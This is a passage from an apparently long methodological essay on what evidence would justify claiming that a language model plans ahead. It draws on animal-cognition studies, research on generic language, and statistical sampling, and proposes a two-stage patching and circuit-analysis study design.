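Even if it is true that a model plans ahead, we can't predict from that alone whether it will plan in an untested task. We would also need to know how often it plans in tested tasks, and have some reason to think the new task is like them. Similarly, a sailor who knows only that typhoons occur in an area can't work out the chance of meeting one tomorrow.

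Readers make such predictions anyway. Clelland and Haigh (2025) note in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* that people need very little evidence to accept a generic. Yet Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, review earlier work in which undergraduates took generics to cover almost all members of a kind. A generic justified by a few cases can therefore lead readers to infer that nearly all cases are the same.

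Scientists often write in generics. DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019), in *Generic language in scientific communication*, examined the titles, highlights and abstracts of 1,149 psychology articles and found at least one generic in 89% of them. A generic describes "What 5-year-olds do" rather than "What the 5-year-olds in this study did", as Callanan explained to UC Santa Cruz (2019). The 1,578 readers in their experiments judged results to be more important and more general when they were stated in generic language. Generics were more common in shorter formats, which is consistent with Anthropic's public summary dropping the "often" that appeared in the rabbit case study.

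Peters and colleagues measured the effect of wording more closely. They showed 432 people 18 research conclusions, worded as generics, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might", and asked how widely each applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The past tense lowered ratings by 0.36 points and hedging by 0.30. Laypeople read the generics more broadly than most of the scientists did, and two chatbots rated them as broader still.

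The effect is small, a third of a point, but avoiding it has little downside. Readers found the past-tense versions slightly more credible than the generic ones, though slightly less impactful. "Claude planned the end of this couplet" is safer than "Claude plans ahead", and it reports what the experiment found.

### Abilities, and what can block them

Foresight is supposed to be an ability, and one success rarely establishes an ability. Someone who hits the bullseye once may have been lucky. If she hits it regularly, from different distances and with different darts, neither luck nor a peculiarity of one dart is a good explanation. The interventions on the rabbit couplet make luck unlikely, but they can't show that the mechanism would work for other poems or other tasks.

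An ability always comes with a range of conditions, which people often leave unstated. A child who "can swim" may be able to swim in a warm pool but not in a rough sea, so whether she can swim depends partly on which of these the speaker has in mind. People often disagree about whether a model can plan because they have different conditions in mind.

People can also have an ability without showing it. A pianist with a broken wrist, for example, still knows how to play. But if researchers may explain every failure as a blocked ability, no failure can count against the claim that the ability exists. So they need independent evidence that something blocked it.

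The best evidence that a model has an ability despite failing at a task comes from its internals. If the mechanism is working while the output is wrong, as when Leela looks ahead to a winning sacrifice and then plays a safe move, the ability is not simply missing. Researchers can also specify the obstacle in advance, remove it and see whether the model succeeds again. They then have to check that the change didn't supply the ability, for example by making the same change in cases where there is no sign of the mechanism. If performance improves just as much there, the change is doing something other than removing an obstacle.

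Leela's preference for safety is stored in the same weights as its look-ahead, whereas the pianist's wrist is separate from her musical skill. Understanding Leela requires knowing about the look-ahead, but predicting its next move also requires knowing about the preference.

The working definition requires foresight to guide action, so Leela isn't exercising foresight when something overrides its look-ahead. These failures don't show that Leela lacks the ability, because its look-ahead does influence the move in many other positions. If something overrode the look-ahead in every position, it would be misleading to say that the network had foresight.

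### The dispute over planning in animals

Psychologists have argued about the same questions in animals for about twenty years. They usually have to infer the mechanism from behaviour, but they too have found impressive performance in a few narrow tasks and disagree about what to conclude from it.

In 2007, Raby and colleagues reported that scrub-jays, birds that hide food to eat later, seemed to provide for the next morning's breakfast. For six days, each jay spent each morning in one of two compartments. Only one offered food for the first two hours. The food was powdered, so the birds couldn't store it. On the sixth evening, they received whole items for the first time and could enter both compartments. According to the review *Time in mind*, the eight birds hid an average of about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other.

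The birds could store food only once, so they couldn't have learned from the results of earlier storing. But they might have chosen where to store it without any idea of the next day. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that jays tend to avoid storing a food where they have already found it, which would spread out their supplies and protect them from thieves.

*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which the two explanations predict different behaviour. Each jay visited three compartments in turn, one a day for nine days, and in one experiment it found food every other day. A bird that found food on the first day should expect to be back in the first compartment on day ten with nothing to eat, so a planner would store food there. A bird that was evening out its supplies would store food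 in the second compartment, which had held food on only one of three visits, compared with two for each of the others.

In a statistical comparison, the best explanation for the six birds' behavior in this experiment was that they spread their food evenly across the three compartments, with a probability of 0.72. The probability was 0.16 that they were evening out supplies and 0.002 that they were planning.

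This could mean that Eurasian jays can't plan their storing, or that something kept them from doing it. Amodio and colleagues list several possible obstacles. Each daily visit lasted only 15 minutes, compared with two hours in the earlier study. The food also moved around on a schedule that a wild jay would hardly ever meet, and each bird had only one test. The researchers couldn't tell whether these obstacles mattered, because neither hypothesis includes a prediction of how much a jay should be able to keep track of. A claim about planning in language models has the same problem if nobody says in advance where the planning should fail.

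Another test is whether an animal can act for a need it doesn't currently have. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can do this. Researchers fed jays one food until they lost interest in it, then let them store food for later. Amodio and colleagues report that the jays preferred to store the food that would be unavailable later, even when they had little desire for it. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* recounts an objection by the psychologists Suddendorf and Corballis that the jays hadn't preferred the food they would want more in the future. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reviews studies of other species, in which squirrel monkeys passed a test of this kind, while rats and rhesus macaques seemed to fail.

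### Tools, bottle caps and learned values

Jays evolved to store food, so researchers turned to tasks that animals don't face in the wild. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) describes the two best-known experiments and offers a simpler explanation of both.

In 2006, Mulcahy and Call taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tube or a hook to get a reward from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose between the useful tool and three useless objects. The ape had to leave with its choice and could use it when it returned an hour later, or 14 hours later in one version. The apes chose correctly more often than the 25% expected by chance.

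In 2017, Kabadayi and Osvath gave ravens a similar choice. The birds had learned to drop a stone into an apparatus and to trade a bottle cap with a person for food. After choosing an object, they had to wait 15 minutes, or 17 hours in one version, before they could use it. In some trials the options also included a small piece of food that they could eat at once, which lowered the chance of picking the useful object at random to 20%. The ravens mostly chose the useful object over the food.

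Lind's explanation is associative learning, in which an animal learns from experience which actions and situations lead to rewards. His model stores two numbers. One, $v$, is the learned value of an action in a given situation, such as taking a bottle cap when one is on offer. The other, $w$, is the learned value of the situation or object itself. After every step, both move towards the value of whatever came next:

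$$\Delta v = \alpha\,(u' + w' - v) \qquad\qquad \Delta w = \alpha\,(u' + w' - w)$$

Here $u'$ is the inborn value of what came next (high for food, zero for a bottle cap), $w'$ is its learned value, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which Lind set to 0.2.

Suppose a raven takes the cap, gives it to a person and receives food worth 6. After the first trial, the sight of the person is worth $0.2 \times 6 = 1.2$, while the cap is still worth nothing. On the second trial, the cap leads to the sight of the person, which now has value, so the cap gains $0.2 \times 1.2 = 0.24$. If every trial succeeds, and we ignore the small penalty for each action, the cap is worth about 3 after eight trials and almost 6 after 35, the number of training trials the ravens had with it. The small piece of food is worth 2, so a raven that learned this way would prefer the cap in the test without representing the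 future trade.

Lind simulated 500 animals in each experiment and reproduced the main patterns, including the better performance of the ravens, which had more training than the apes. A version without $w$ failed and came to prefer the small reward. The full model underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone and fitted one of the ape experiments poorly. In that experiment, the apes would find a reward if they brought the hook back, without having to use it, but they brought it only 2 out of 16 times. Mulcahy and Call had included this experiment to rule out conditioning. Lind thinks it is hard to interpret because the connection between hook and reward was less clear to the apes.

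Lind's simulations show that associative learning could have produced such results, and he claims only that nobody can rule this out. In a reply to critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future one can't currently perceive, in an area for which one has no predisposition. Lind points out that his simulated animals meet this definition, yet they can't imagine an outcome or compare two of them. Anyone who thinks planning requires those abilities needs a stricter definition.

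A stricter test would change the reward's value after training. Suppose a raven is offered the cap after eating so much of the reward food that it no longer wants any. If the bird represents what the cap will bring, it should lose interest immediately, but if it relies on the cap's stored value, it should keep choosing the cap until it has traded it again and found the food unappealing. Lind recommends tests of this kind, in which researchers give no rewards, so that the animals can't learn the right answer during the test.

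His explanation doesn't apply directly to the planning circuits. In the rabbit couplet, the researchers could see features for a particular word and suppress them, so the model stored more than a number for how well things would turn out. But the question of breadth still applies. Bottle caps were foreign to ravens as a species, but the individual birds were familiar with them after 35 trials. If a model was trained on a huge amount of text, that text probably included far more than 35 couplets.

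### Two opposite mistakes

In the 1890s the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule against crediting animals with too much on the basis of one clever performance. The rule, now called Morgan's canon, is that we shouldn't explain behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. Applied to language models, it means we shouldn't infer general foresight from a circuit that links nouns to their articles when the circuit alone explains the result.

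The canon works less well as a general theory of minds. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* discusses the claim that associative learning alone explains all intelligent behaviour in animals. It cites chicks that walk around a barrier to get to something they want, at first moving away from it, without any experience of such problems.

The simpler explanation is also not always clear. Amodio and colleagues note that the two main alternatives to planning can explain all the published experiments on food storing only when combined. A single ability to plan would explain them all. Likewise, if a model planned in fifty unrelated tasks, fifty separate tricks would be a more complicated explanation than one general skill, even though each trick is simple.

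The opposite mistake is to set a standard that people would fail. A chess player who calculates eight moves ahead may still forget an errand, and many people begin a sentence without knowing how it will end. We don't usually conclude that they lack foresight, so a model's failure to plan in Spanish, or in most of its prose, shouldn't automatically disqualify it.

Researchers have concluded too much from apes' failure on a single task. Dufour and Sterck found that apes didn't use an object to trade for food after a delay, and Suddendorf and Corballis cited this as a sign of surprisingly poor foresight. *Great apes can defer exchange* reports a later attempt in which both chimpanzees and orangutans succeeded. It also warns that this success may not show foresight, since after so much training the apes may have picked the object just because it had often brought rewards.

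Human unevenness doesn't excuse every failure by a model, however. People often don't use their foresight, but they can apply it to a very wide range of things. The chess player who forgot the milk can plan a shopping trip when she tries, and she can think ahead in a board game she learned that afternoon. A model that plans only in the kinds of text it has practiced a lot lacks that range.

### Three places to set the threshold

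These considerations suggest three possible standards.

| Threshold | What would meet it | What it would let us predict | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any planning | One couplet with a confirmed planned ending | Almost nothing about other text | Taking a narrow trick for a general ability |
| Planning in most tasks of a domain | Planning on most levels from one Sokoban level generator | What happens on further levels from that generator | Choosing the domain to fit the result |
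| Transfer to unfamiliar tasks | Planning under rules that the model meets for the first time | That the model can plan in many new situations, though it won't always do so | Demanding more than people can do |

If any planning is enough, a model with one circuit for choosing between "a" and "an" has foresight. This standard is clear and easy to apply, but under it, "the model has foresight" means only that the model has at least one planning circuit. The research on generics suggests that readers will take the claim to mean more than that.

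Planning in most tasks of a domain is a more useful standard, because it supports predictions within that domain. It fits claims such as "this network plans when it plays Sokoban". But a narrow adaptation can also meet it. Suppose jays planned every time they stored food and never otherwise. They would pass if the domain were storing food but fail if it were feeding in general. Because the result depends so heavily on how the domain is defined, this standard can't establish an ability that applies to an open-ended range of tasks.

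Transfer fits the working definition best, because it tests for that open range directly. It is also the hardest to test in a language model, because researchers seldom know exactly what was in its training text. They could avoid this problem by inventing a rule that hardly any text follows. For example, they could ask for a rhyming couplet whose second line begins with the number of letters in its last word, so that a line ending in "rabbit" must begin with "six". If they suppress the representation of "rabbit" before the second line begins, and the model then starts that line with "five" and ends it with "habit", it has used a planned word to satisfy a rule it had probably never practised.

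A failure would be informative only if the model could count the letters in "rabbit" when asked, rhyme, and follow an odd instruction that doesn't involve a later word. If it can do all three separately and still can't put the right number first, then the better explanation is that it lacks the ability to plan, rather than that something else blocked that ability.

Success with one invented verse form wouldn't be enough to show foresight, for the same reason that success with one couplet isn't, but a model shouldn't have to succeed at every new task. To set a fair standard, researchers could give the same unfamiliar tasks to people who haven't practised them and use those people's success rate as a guide. Before seeing the model's results, researchers should decide how close to that rate it must come.

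## What sampling and replication would support a general claim?

Researchers can test a general claim on only some of the cases it covers, and they can't choose those cases fairly until they have defined the target population, which is the full set of models, tasks and inputs the claim describes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists "Claiming generality from single distribution" among common mistakes in interpretability papers. A distribution here is a source of inputs, such as a collection of couplets. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) similarly objects that most work in the field interprets one fixed task in one fixed model.

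### Which tasks, and how much does each one count?

Researchers can easily specify a model by naming its exact version. Specifying the tasks is harder because the field has no agreed list of them and no rule for where one task ends and the next begins. Verse could count as one task, or couplets, limericks and sonnets could count as three. Anyone who makes a claim about "most tasks" therefore has to publish the list they sampled from, called a sampling frame, and the result applies only to that list. Two teams with different lists could correctly report different rates of planning.

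The answer also depends on how much each task counts. If a model plans on a share $r_t$ of the inputs for task $t$, and that task has weight $w_t$, the overall rate is

$$\frac{\sum_t w_t r_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Suppose a model always plans when it writes code, and never when it writes letters or gives medical advice. If the three tasks count equally, its overall planning rate is 33%. If 70% of requests are for letters, 28% for code and 2% for medical advice, weighting the tasks by use gives 28%. Someone mainly worried about serious mistakes might count each medical request a hundred times as heavily, and then the rate falls to 9%. Researchers should choose the weights before they see the results.

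Researchers who sample requests instead of tasks don't need a list of tasks. A company could draw 1,000 of its users' requests at random, test whether the model plans when answering each one, and sort the requests into tasks afterwards. Outsiders rarely have such records, so they would need to use public collections of prompts, whose writers may not be typical users. A random sample of 1,000 would also contain only about 20 requests for medical advice.

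Researchers can oversample rare requests if they weight each result by that type of request's share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. If medical advice makes up 2% of requests but 20% of the sample, each medical result gets a weight of 0.02/0.20, or 0.1. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes this correction for choosing interventions, and the same arithmetic works for inputs.

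Asiaee also treats the interventions as part of the target population. One experiment compared a small network that recognises handwritten digits with simplified versions that kept half the units in one layer. Asiaee swapped activity between images in both the original and the simplified networks and checked whether their answers matched. When each unit had a 10% chance of a swap, the best simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time. At a 50% chance, it agreed only 69% of the time. A report of how often a model plans should likewise describe the interventions used to measure it.

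### Sampling words as well as people

The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued in the mid-twentieth century that an experiment should sample situations as carefully as it samples people, which he called representative design. In one of his studies, an experimenter interrupted a student at irregular moments of her normal day and asked her to judge the size of whatever she was looking at. The equivalent for a language model would be to test for planning at random points in its ordinary output.

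Herbert Clark applied a similar idea to language in 1973. Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. A psychologist who treats only the people as a sample can conclude that other people would probably also read those nouns faster than those verbs. It would be a mistake to conclude that people read nouns faster in general, because another 20 nouns might have given a different result. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because it involves treating the chosen words as if they were the whole language.

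Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to measure how much this can inflate false positives. In extreme cases, the uncorrected tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended, which means at least half the time for a test with an intended rate of 5%. The corrected tests were very conservative when there was little variation to correct for, so they could easily miss real effects.

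In *The generalizability crisis* (2022), Tal Yarkoni extended the criticism to tasks, instructions and everything else that psychologists usually hold constant. He argued that their verbal conclusions are often far broader than their statistics can support. Lakens, Tunç and Tunç replied in *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022) that nobody can define the full range of ways to measure a psychological concept. This is a serious problem for claims about foresight, whose range is open by definition, but less of a problem for claims about a published list of tasks, which anyone can sample at random.

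Another reply, *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), argues that generalisation comes from theories about what different cases have in common. A theory of when a model learns to connect a planned word to the words leading up to it would let researchers predict which tasks involve planning. But they would still have to test those predictions on tasks they hadn't used to develop the theory, which a random sample would provide.

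### What the existing samples can support

Lindsey and colleagues injected two words into 25 randomly chosen poems and succeeded 70% of the time. With a success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent trials, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.96. If all 50 injections are independent, the interval runs from about 56% to 81%. But if injecting "rabbit" fails in a poem, injecting "green" may also fail there, so treating the 25 poems as the units is safer and gives about 50% to 84%.

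Both intervals are about control over the last word in poems from one collection. To estimate how much the rate varies between tasks, researchers would need its variance across $k$ tasks:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - \bar r)^2$$

With one task, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Using 2,500 poems would narrow the interval to 68–72%, but they would still cover only one task.

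The line-break result for Gemma-3-27B has a similar weakness at the level of prompts. Ma and Rui drew 20 samples from each of five pairs of prompts, and samples from the same pair tend to resemble each other. Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if samples from one pair are no more alike than samples from different pairs, and 1 if they are identical. In general, $k$ groups of $m$ samples are worth

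$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent samples. Ma and Rui don't report $\rho$. If it were 0.2, their 100 samples would be worth 100/4.8, or about 21.

In their main analysis, Ma and Rui account for dependence between samples by resampling whole pairs, which gives an interval of 48–78% around their rate of 63%. Treating the samples as independent would have given 53–72%. For the version that patches every layer at once, however, they treat the samples as independent and report 67% with an interval of 57–75%. With 21 effective samples, the interval would be about 46–83%. Gemma-3-27B would still stand out clearly, since the other 13 models scored at most 7%.

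Drawing more samples from the same five pairs would hardly help. Even 1,000 samples per pair would be worth just under 25 independent samples. Fifty pairs with two samples each would take the same 100 runs that Ma and Rui used, but would be worth 83 independent samples.

The formula also applies to tasks. If results within a task had a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 prompts would be worth 48 independent ones when spread over 10 tasks, and 357 when spread over 100. A study of planning in general should therefore use many tasks with a few prompts each, although this would provide little evidence about any single task.

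Now suppose that researchers draw 30 tasks at random, and the model plans in all of them. If a share $x$ of all the tasks on the list involved no planning, the chance of this result would be $(1-x)^{30}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$x = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

If researchers drew 30 tasks at random from a list and found planning in all of them, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the tasks on the list lack planning. To bring this limit below 5% they would need to find planning in all of 59 randomly drawn tasks, and below 1%, in all of 299. The calculation is invalid if they choose tasks because they seem to call for planning.

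Planning in 21 of the 30 tasks would be enough to support the claim that the model plans in most tasks, because the 95% Wilson interval would be 52–83%, which lies above one half. Planning in 20 would fall just short, because the interval would include one half.

### A two-stage design

Researchers could carry out such a study with existing methods. The design proposed here combines a quick test on many tasks with a full circuit analysis on some of them.

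In the first stage, researchers draw perhaps 200 tasks at random from a published list and write ten pairs of prompts for each. The prompts in a pair should lead to different later words but have the same wording just before the model starts to write, like two first lines of a couplet that differ only in their rhyme word. They patch activity from one prompt into the other at a point after the difference, leaving the original cue in place. They then check whether the later word changes and whether the words before it change to suit it.

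This kind of patching needs no auxiliary network and little data. Steering needs more data. Ma and Rui ran 1,000 prompts to compute their steering vectors. To check that the new rhyme didn't come from merely disrupting the model, they also tried replacing the activity at the rhyme word with zeros, or with activity from a sentence about the weather. The new rhyme then almost never appeared.

The wording of the prompts should vary within each task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits, even for the same task. They argue that one circuit that explains a whole task may be hard to find, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. Ten prompt pairs with the same template would sample only one template.

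In the second stage, researchers trace circuits in a random subset of the tasks, including some where the cheap test found nothing. This shows how often the cheap test is wrong in each direction. Suppose it finds planning in 120 of the 200 tasks. The researchers analyse 20 of these and confirm planning in 16. They also analyse 20 of the other 80 and find planning in 2. Their estimate for all the tasks on the list is

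$$0.6 \times \frac{16}{20} + 0.4 \times \frac{2}{20} = 0.52$$

The 95% interval is about 39–65%, so they couldn't yet say that the model plans in most tasks. Most of the uncertainty comes from the second stage. If they analysed 60 tasks in each group and found the same proportions, the interval would narrow to 44–60%.

This estimate assumes that the full analysis is always right. If researchers can't interpret a circuit, they should mark the task as undecided and report the overall rate twice, once with all the undecided tasks counted as planning and once with none of them.

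### Safeguards

Researchers should decide before the study what counts as planning and how they will look for it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) identifies eight choices researchers make when searching for a circuit, such as how to disable components, how to score the output and how large the circuit may be. Even two options for each would allow 256 analyses. On the one model and task in that paper, circuits found by different defensible analyses varied considerably, though less than random circuits of the same size (0.27 compared with 0.42 on the paper's measure of instability).

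*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats finding a circuit as a statistical estimation problem and notes that researchers rarely report how uncertain their circuits are.

Researchers also need a rule for when to stop testing. If they check the results as they come in and stop when the numbers look good, an ordinary confidence interval will be too narrow. Asiaee recommends a confidence sequence, which stays valid however often they check. With the simplest version, estimating a rate to within five percentage points takes about 4,200 tests, compared with 738 if researchers fix the number in advance. A more efficient version reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

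The study should also include tasks where planning is impossible, to measure how often the test detects plans that aren't there. For example, a user could wait until the model has written half of its answer, then give it a randomly chosen word to end on. Any plan for that word detected in the first half is a false positive. If 30 such tasks produced no false positives, the researchers could be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below about 10%. Ma and Rui used ordinary text as their comparison, which is sensible in a study of rhyme but would be circular here, because how often a model plans in ordinary text is part of the question.

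Finally, researchers should set aside some tasks and test them only after they finish adjusting their methods. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, described in *MIB* (2025), does something similar for methods of finding circuits. It has a public test set and a private one, which uses names and objects that are new to the entrants. A circuit that depends on quirks of the public examples should do worse on the private ones. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining methods and filtering out unstable components worked particularly well in a competition that used this benchmark. New names and objects test whether a circuit carries over within a task, so researchers would have to set aside whole tasks to test a claim about most tasks.

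### Testing the circuits

The second stage also needs a standard for judging circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) proposes three strict tests and two that are more flexible.

| Test | What a circuit has to do to pass |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | Perform about as well as the whole model, so that each beats the other about equally often |
| Independence | Contain everything relevant to the task, so that the performance of the rest of the model is unrelated to that of the whole |
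| Minimality | Contain no connection that matters as little as one added at random |
| Sufficiency | Reproduce the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of random circuits |
| Partial necessity | Do more damage when removed than at least 90% of random circuits |

For the equivalence test, let $\Delta$ be the circuit's score on an input minus the model's score. A circuit passes unless the data show that it violates

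$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1$$

Shi and colleagues tried the three strict tests on six circuits. Two came from networks that researchers had built to contain a known circuit, and both passed all three tests. The other four came from trained networks. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed two tests, and one for predicting variable names in Python documentation passed one. The two circuits from the language model GPT-2 failed all three. One is the well-known circuit for sentences about Mary and John. The other completes a date with a later year, and about half of its connections could be removed without reducing its accuracy.

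The four circuits did much better on the sufficiency test. Even the two from GPT-2 reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits that were 90% as large as the model. So circuits from trained models can be informative without being complete or exact. A planning study that accepted only perfect circuits would probably reject all of them.

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless the data provide strong evidence against it, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often bad circuits pass. Researchers should fix the number of inputs in advance and check that the tests can reject a circuit known to be wrong.

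None of the five tests is specific to planning. A circuit could pass all of them by producing the right last word, even if it had no effect on the words before it. Researchers could test for that effect by scoring how strongly the earlier words favour the planned word and applying the sufficiency and partial necessity tests to that score. Where the circuits for two tasks look different, the transfer test from Makou and colleagues could show whether the circuits perform the same function.

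### Other models and other training runs

To support a claim about a class of models, researchers need to test a sample of them. Models in one family share much of their design and training data, so they resemble each other, as paired prompts do. If the correlation within a family were 0.5, the 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested would provide about as much information as seven independent models.

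Researchers also have to say what another model must have in common with the original. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott lists five ways in which components of two models can correspond. They can have the same function, occupy similar positions, appear at the same stage of training, connect to other components in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of weight space. Only the same function is strictly necessary, so a planning circuit in another model would count as a replication even if it were in a different layer.

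Trott tested some of these ideas on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using Pythia models of four small sizes, each trained from nine random starting points. In all of them, strong attention to the previous token emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, but the layer it appeared in varied, even between models of the same size. These results show why repeated training runs are useful, since one model of each size couldn't have shown which of these properties depend on chance. Trott studied only where the heads attend, so the results don't show that the heads have the same function.

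As Trott points out, developers build models for commercial or research purposes, so the available models aren't a representative sample of the possible ones. Researchers who make a claim about "language models" should specify whether they mean only existing models or also those that people might build later.

### Which design fits which claim?

The five claims that someone might make by saying "the model plans ahead" need very different amounts of evidence.

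| Claim | Design | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism operated on this input | Suppress a representation that the model formed by itself, with random changes as a control | The later word and its lead-up both change as predicted |
| The model plans when doing this task | A random sample of the task's inputs, in varied wordings | For "usually", planning on at least 60 of 100 independent inputs |
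| The model plans across most tasks | The two-stage design, with tasks drawn at random | At least 21 of 30 tasks, or more if the cheap test makes mistakes |
| The model has foresight as a standing ability | The two-stage design on newly invented tasks, with people as a comparison | A success rate that the researchers set in advance |
| Models of this kind have foresight | The foresight study repeated in several families and training runs | No exceptions in 30 independent models would put the share of exceptions below about 10% |

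Foresight is the hardest to sample because it covers an open-ended range of tasks. Researchers could sample more of that range by generating many variations on the couplet whose second line begins with the number of letters in its last word. They could combine ten kinds of text with ten properties of the text's last word (such as its length or first letter) and five earlier places where the model has to state the property. This would give 500 tasks, few of which the model has probably been trained on. The result would apply only to those 500 tasks, and readers would have to judge whether they are varied enough to count as evidence of foresight.

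### Is this too expensive?

Tracing a single circuit takes a lot of work, but a broad patching survey is feasible. Two samples from each of the ten prompt pairs in 200 tasks, with and without patching, come to 8,000 short texts. Ma and Rui generated about 12,400 for their layer-by-layer patching of Gemma-3-27B alone (100 samples at each of two positions in each of 62 layers). Patching all the layers at once worked about as well in that model, so the survey could skip the search for the best layer.

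Testing a known circuit can also take few runs. In GPT-2, Asiaee needed 102 runs to confirm that the circuit for the Mary and John sentences recovers at least 90% of the model's normal behaviour on average. That score hardly varied between sentences. Planning tests often have all-or-nothing results, so they would need more runs.

The full analysis takes more work. Ma and Rui describe training the auxiliary network as "effectively a second training run", but researchers need to do it only once per model. Anthropic's public summary of the Claude study says that understanding the circuit for even a short prompt takes a few hours of human effort. At four hours per prompt, analysing five prompts in each of 40 tasks would take 800 hours, or about 20 weeks for one person. The Claude study had 27 authors, so a company could manage this for one model.

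The objection is stronger for claims about whole classes of models, because each model needs its own auxiliary network. Repeated training runs are also scarce. The largest Pythia model in Trott's study has 410 million parameters. It is smaller than the smallest Qwen-3 model that Hanna and Ameisen tested, which wrote "a" every time. Models this small may not plan at all. Researchers can compare different families, but they can't easily tell whether a difference in planning comes from the design, the training data or chance until someone releases several larger models that differ only in their random starting points.
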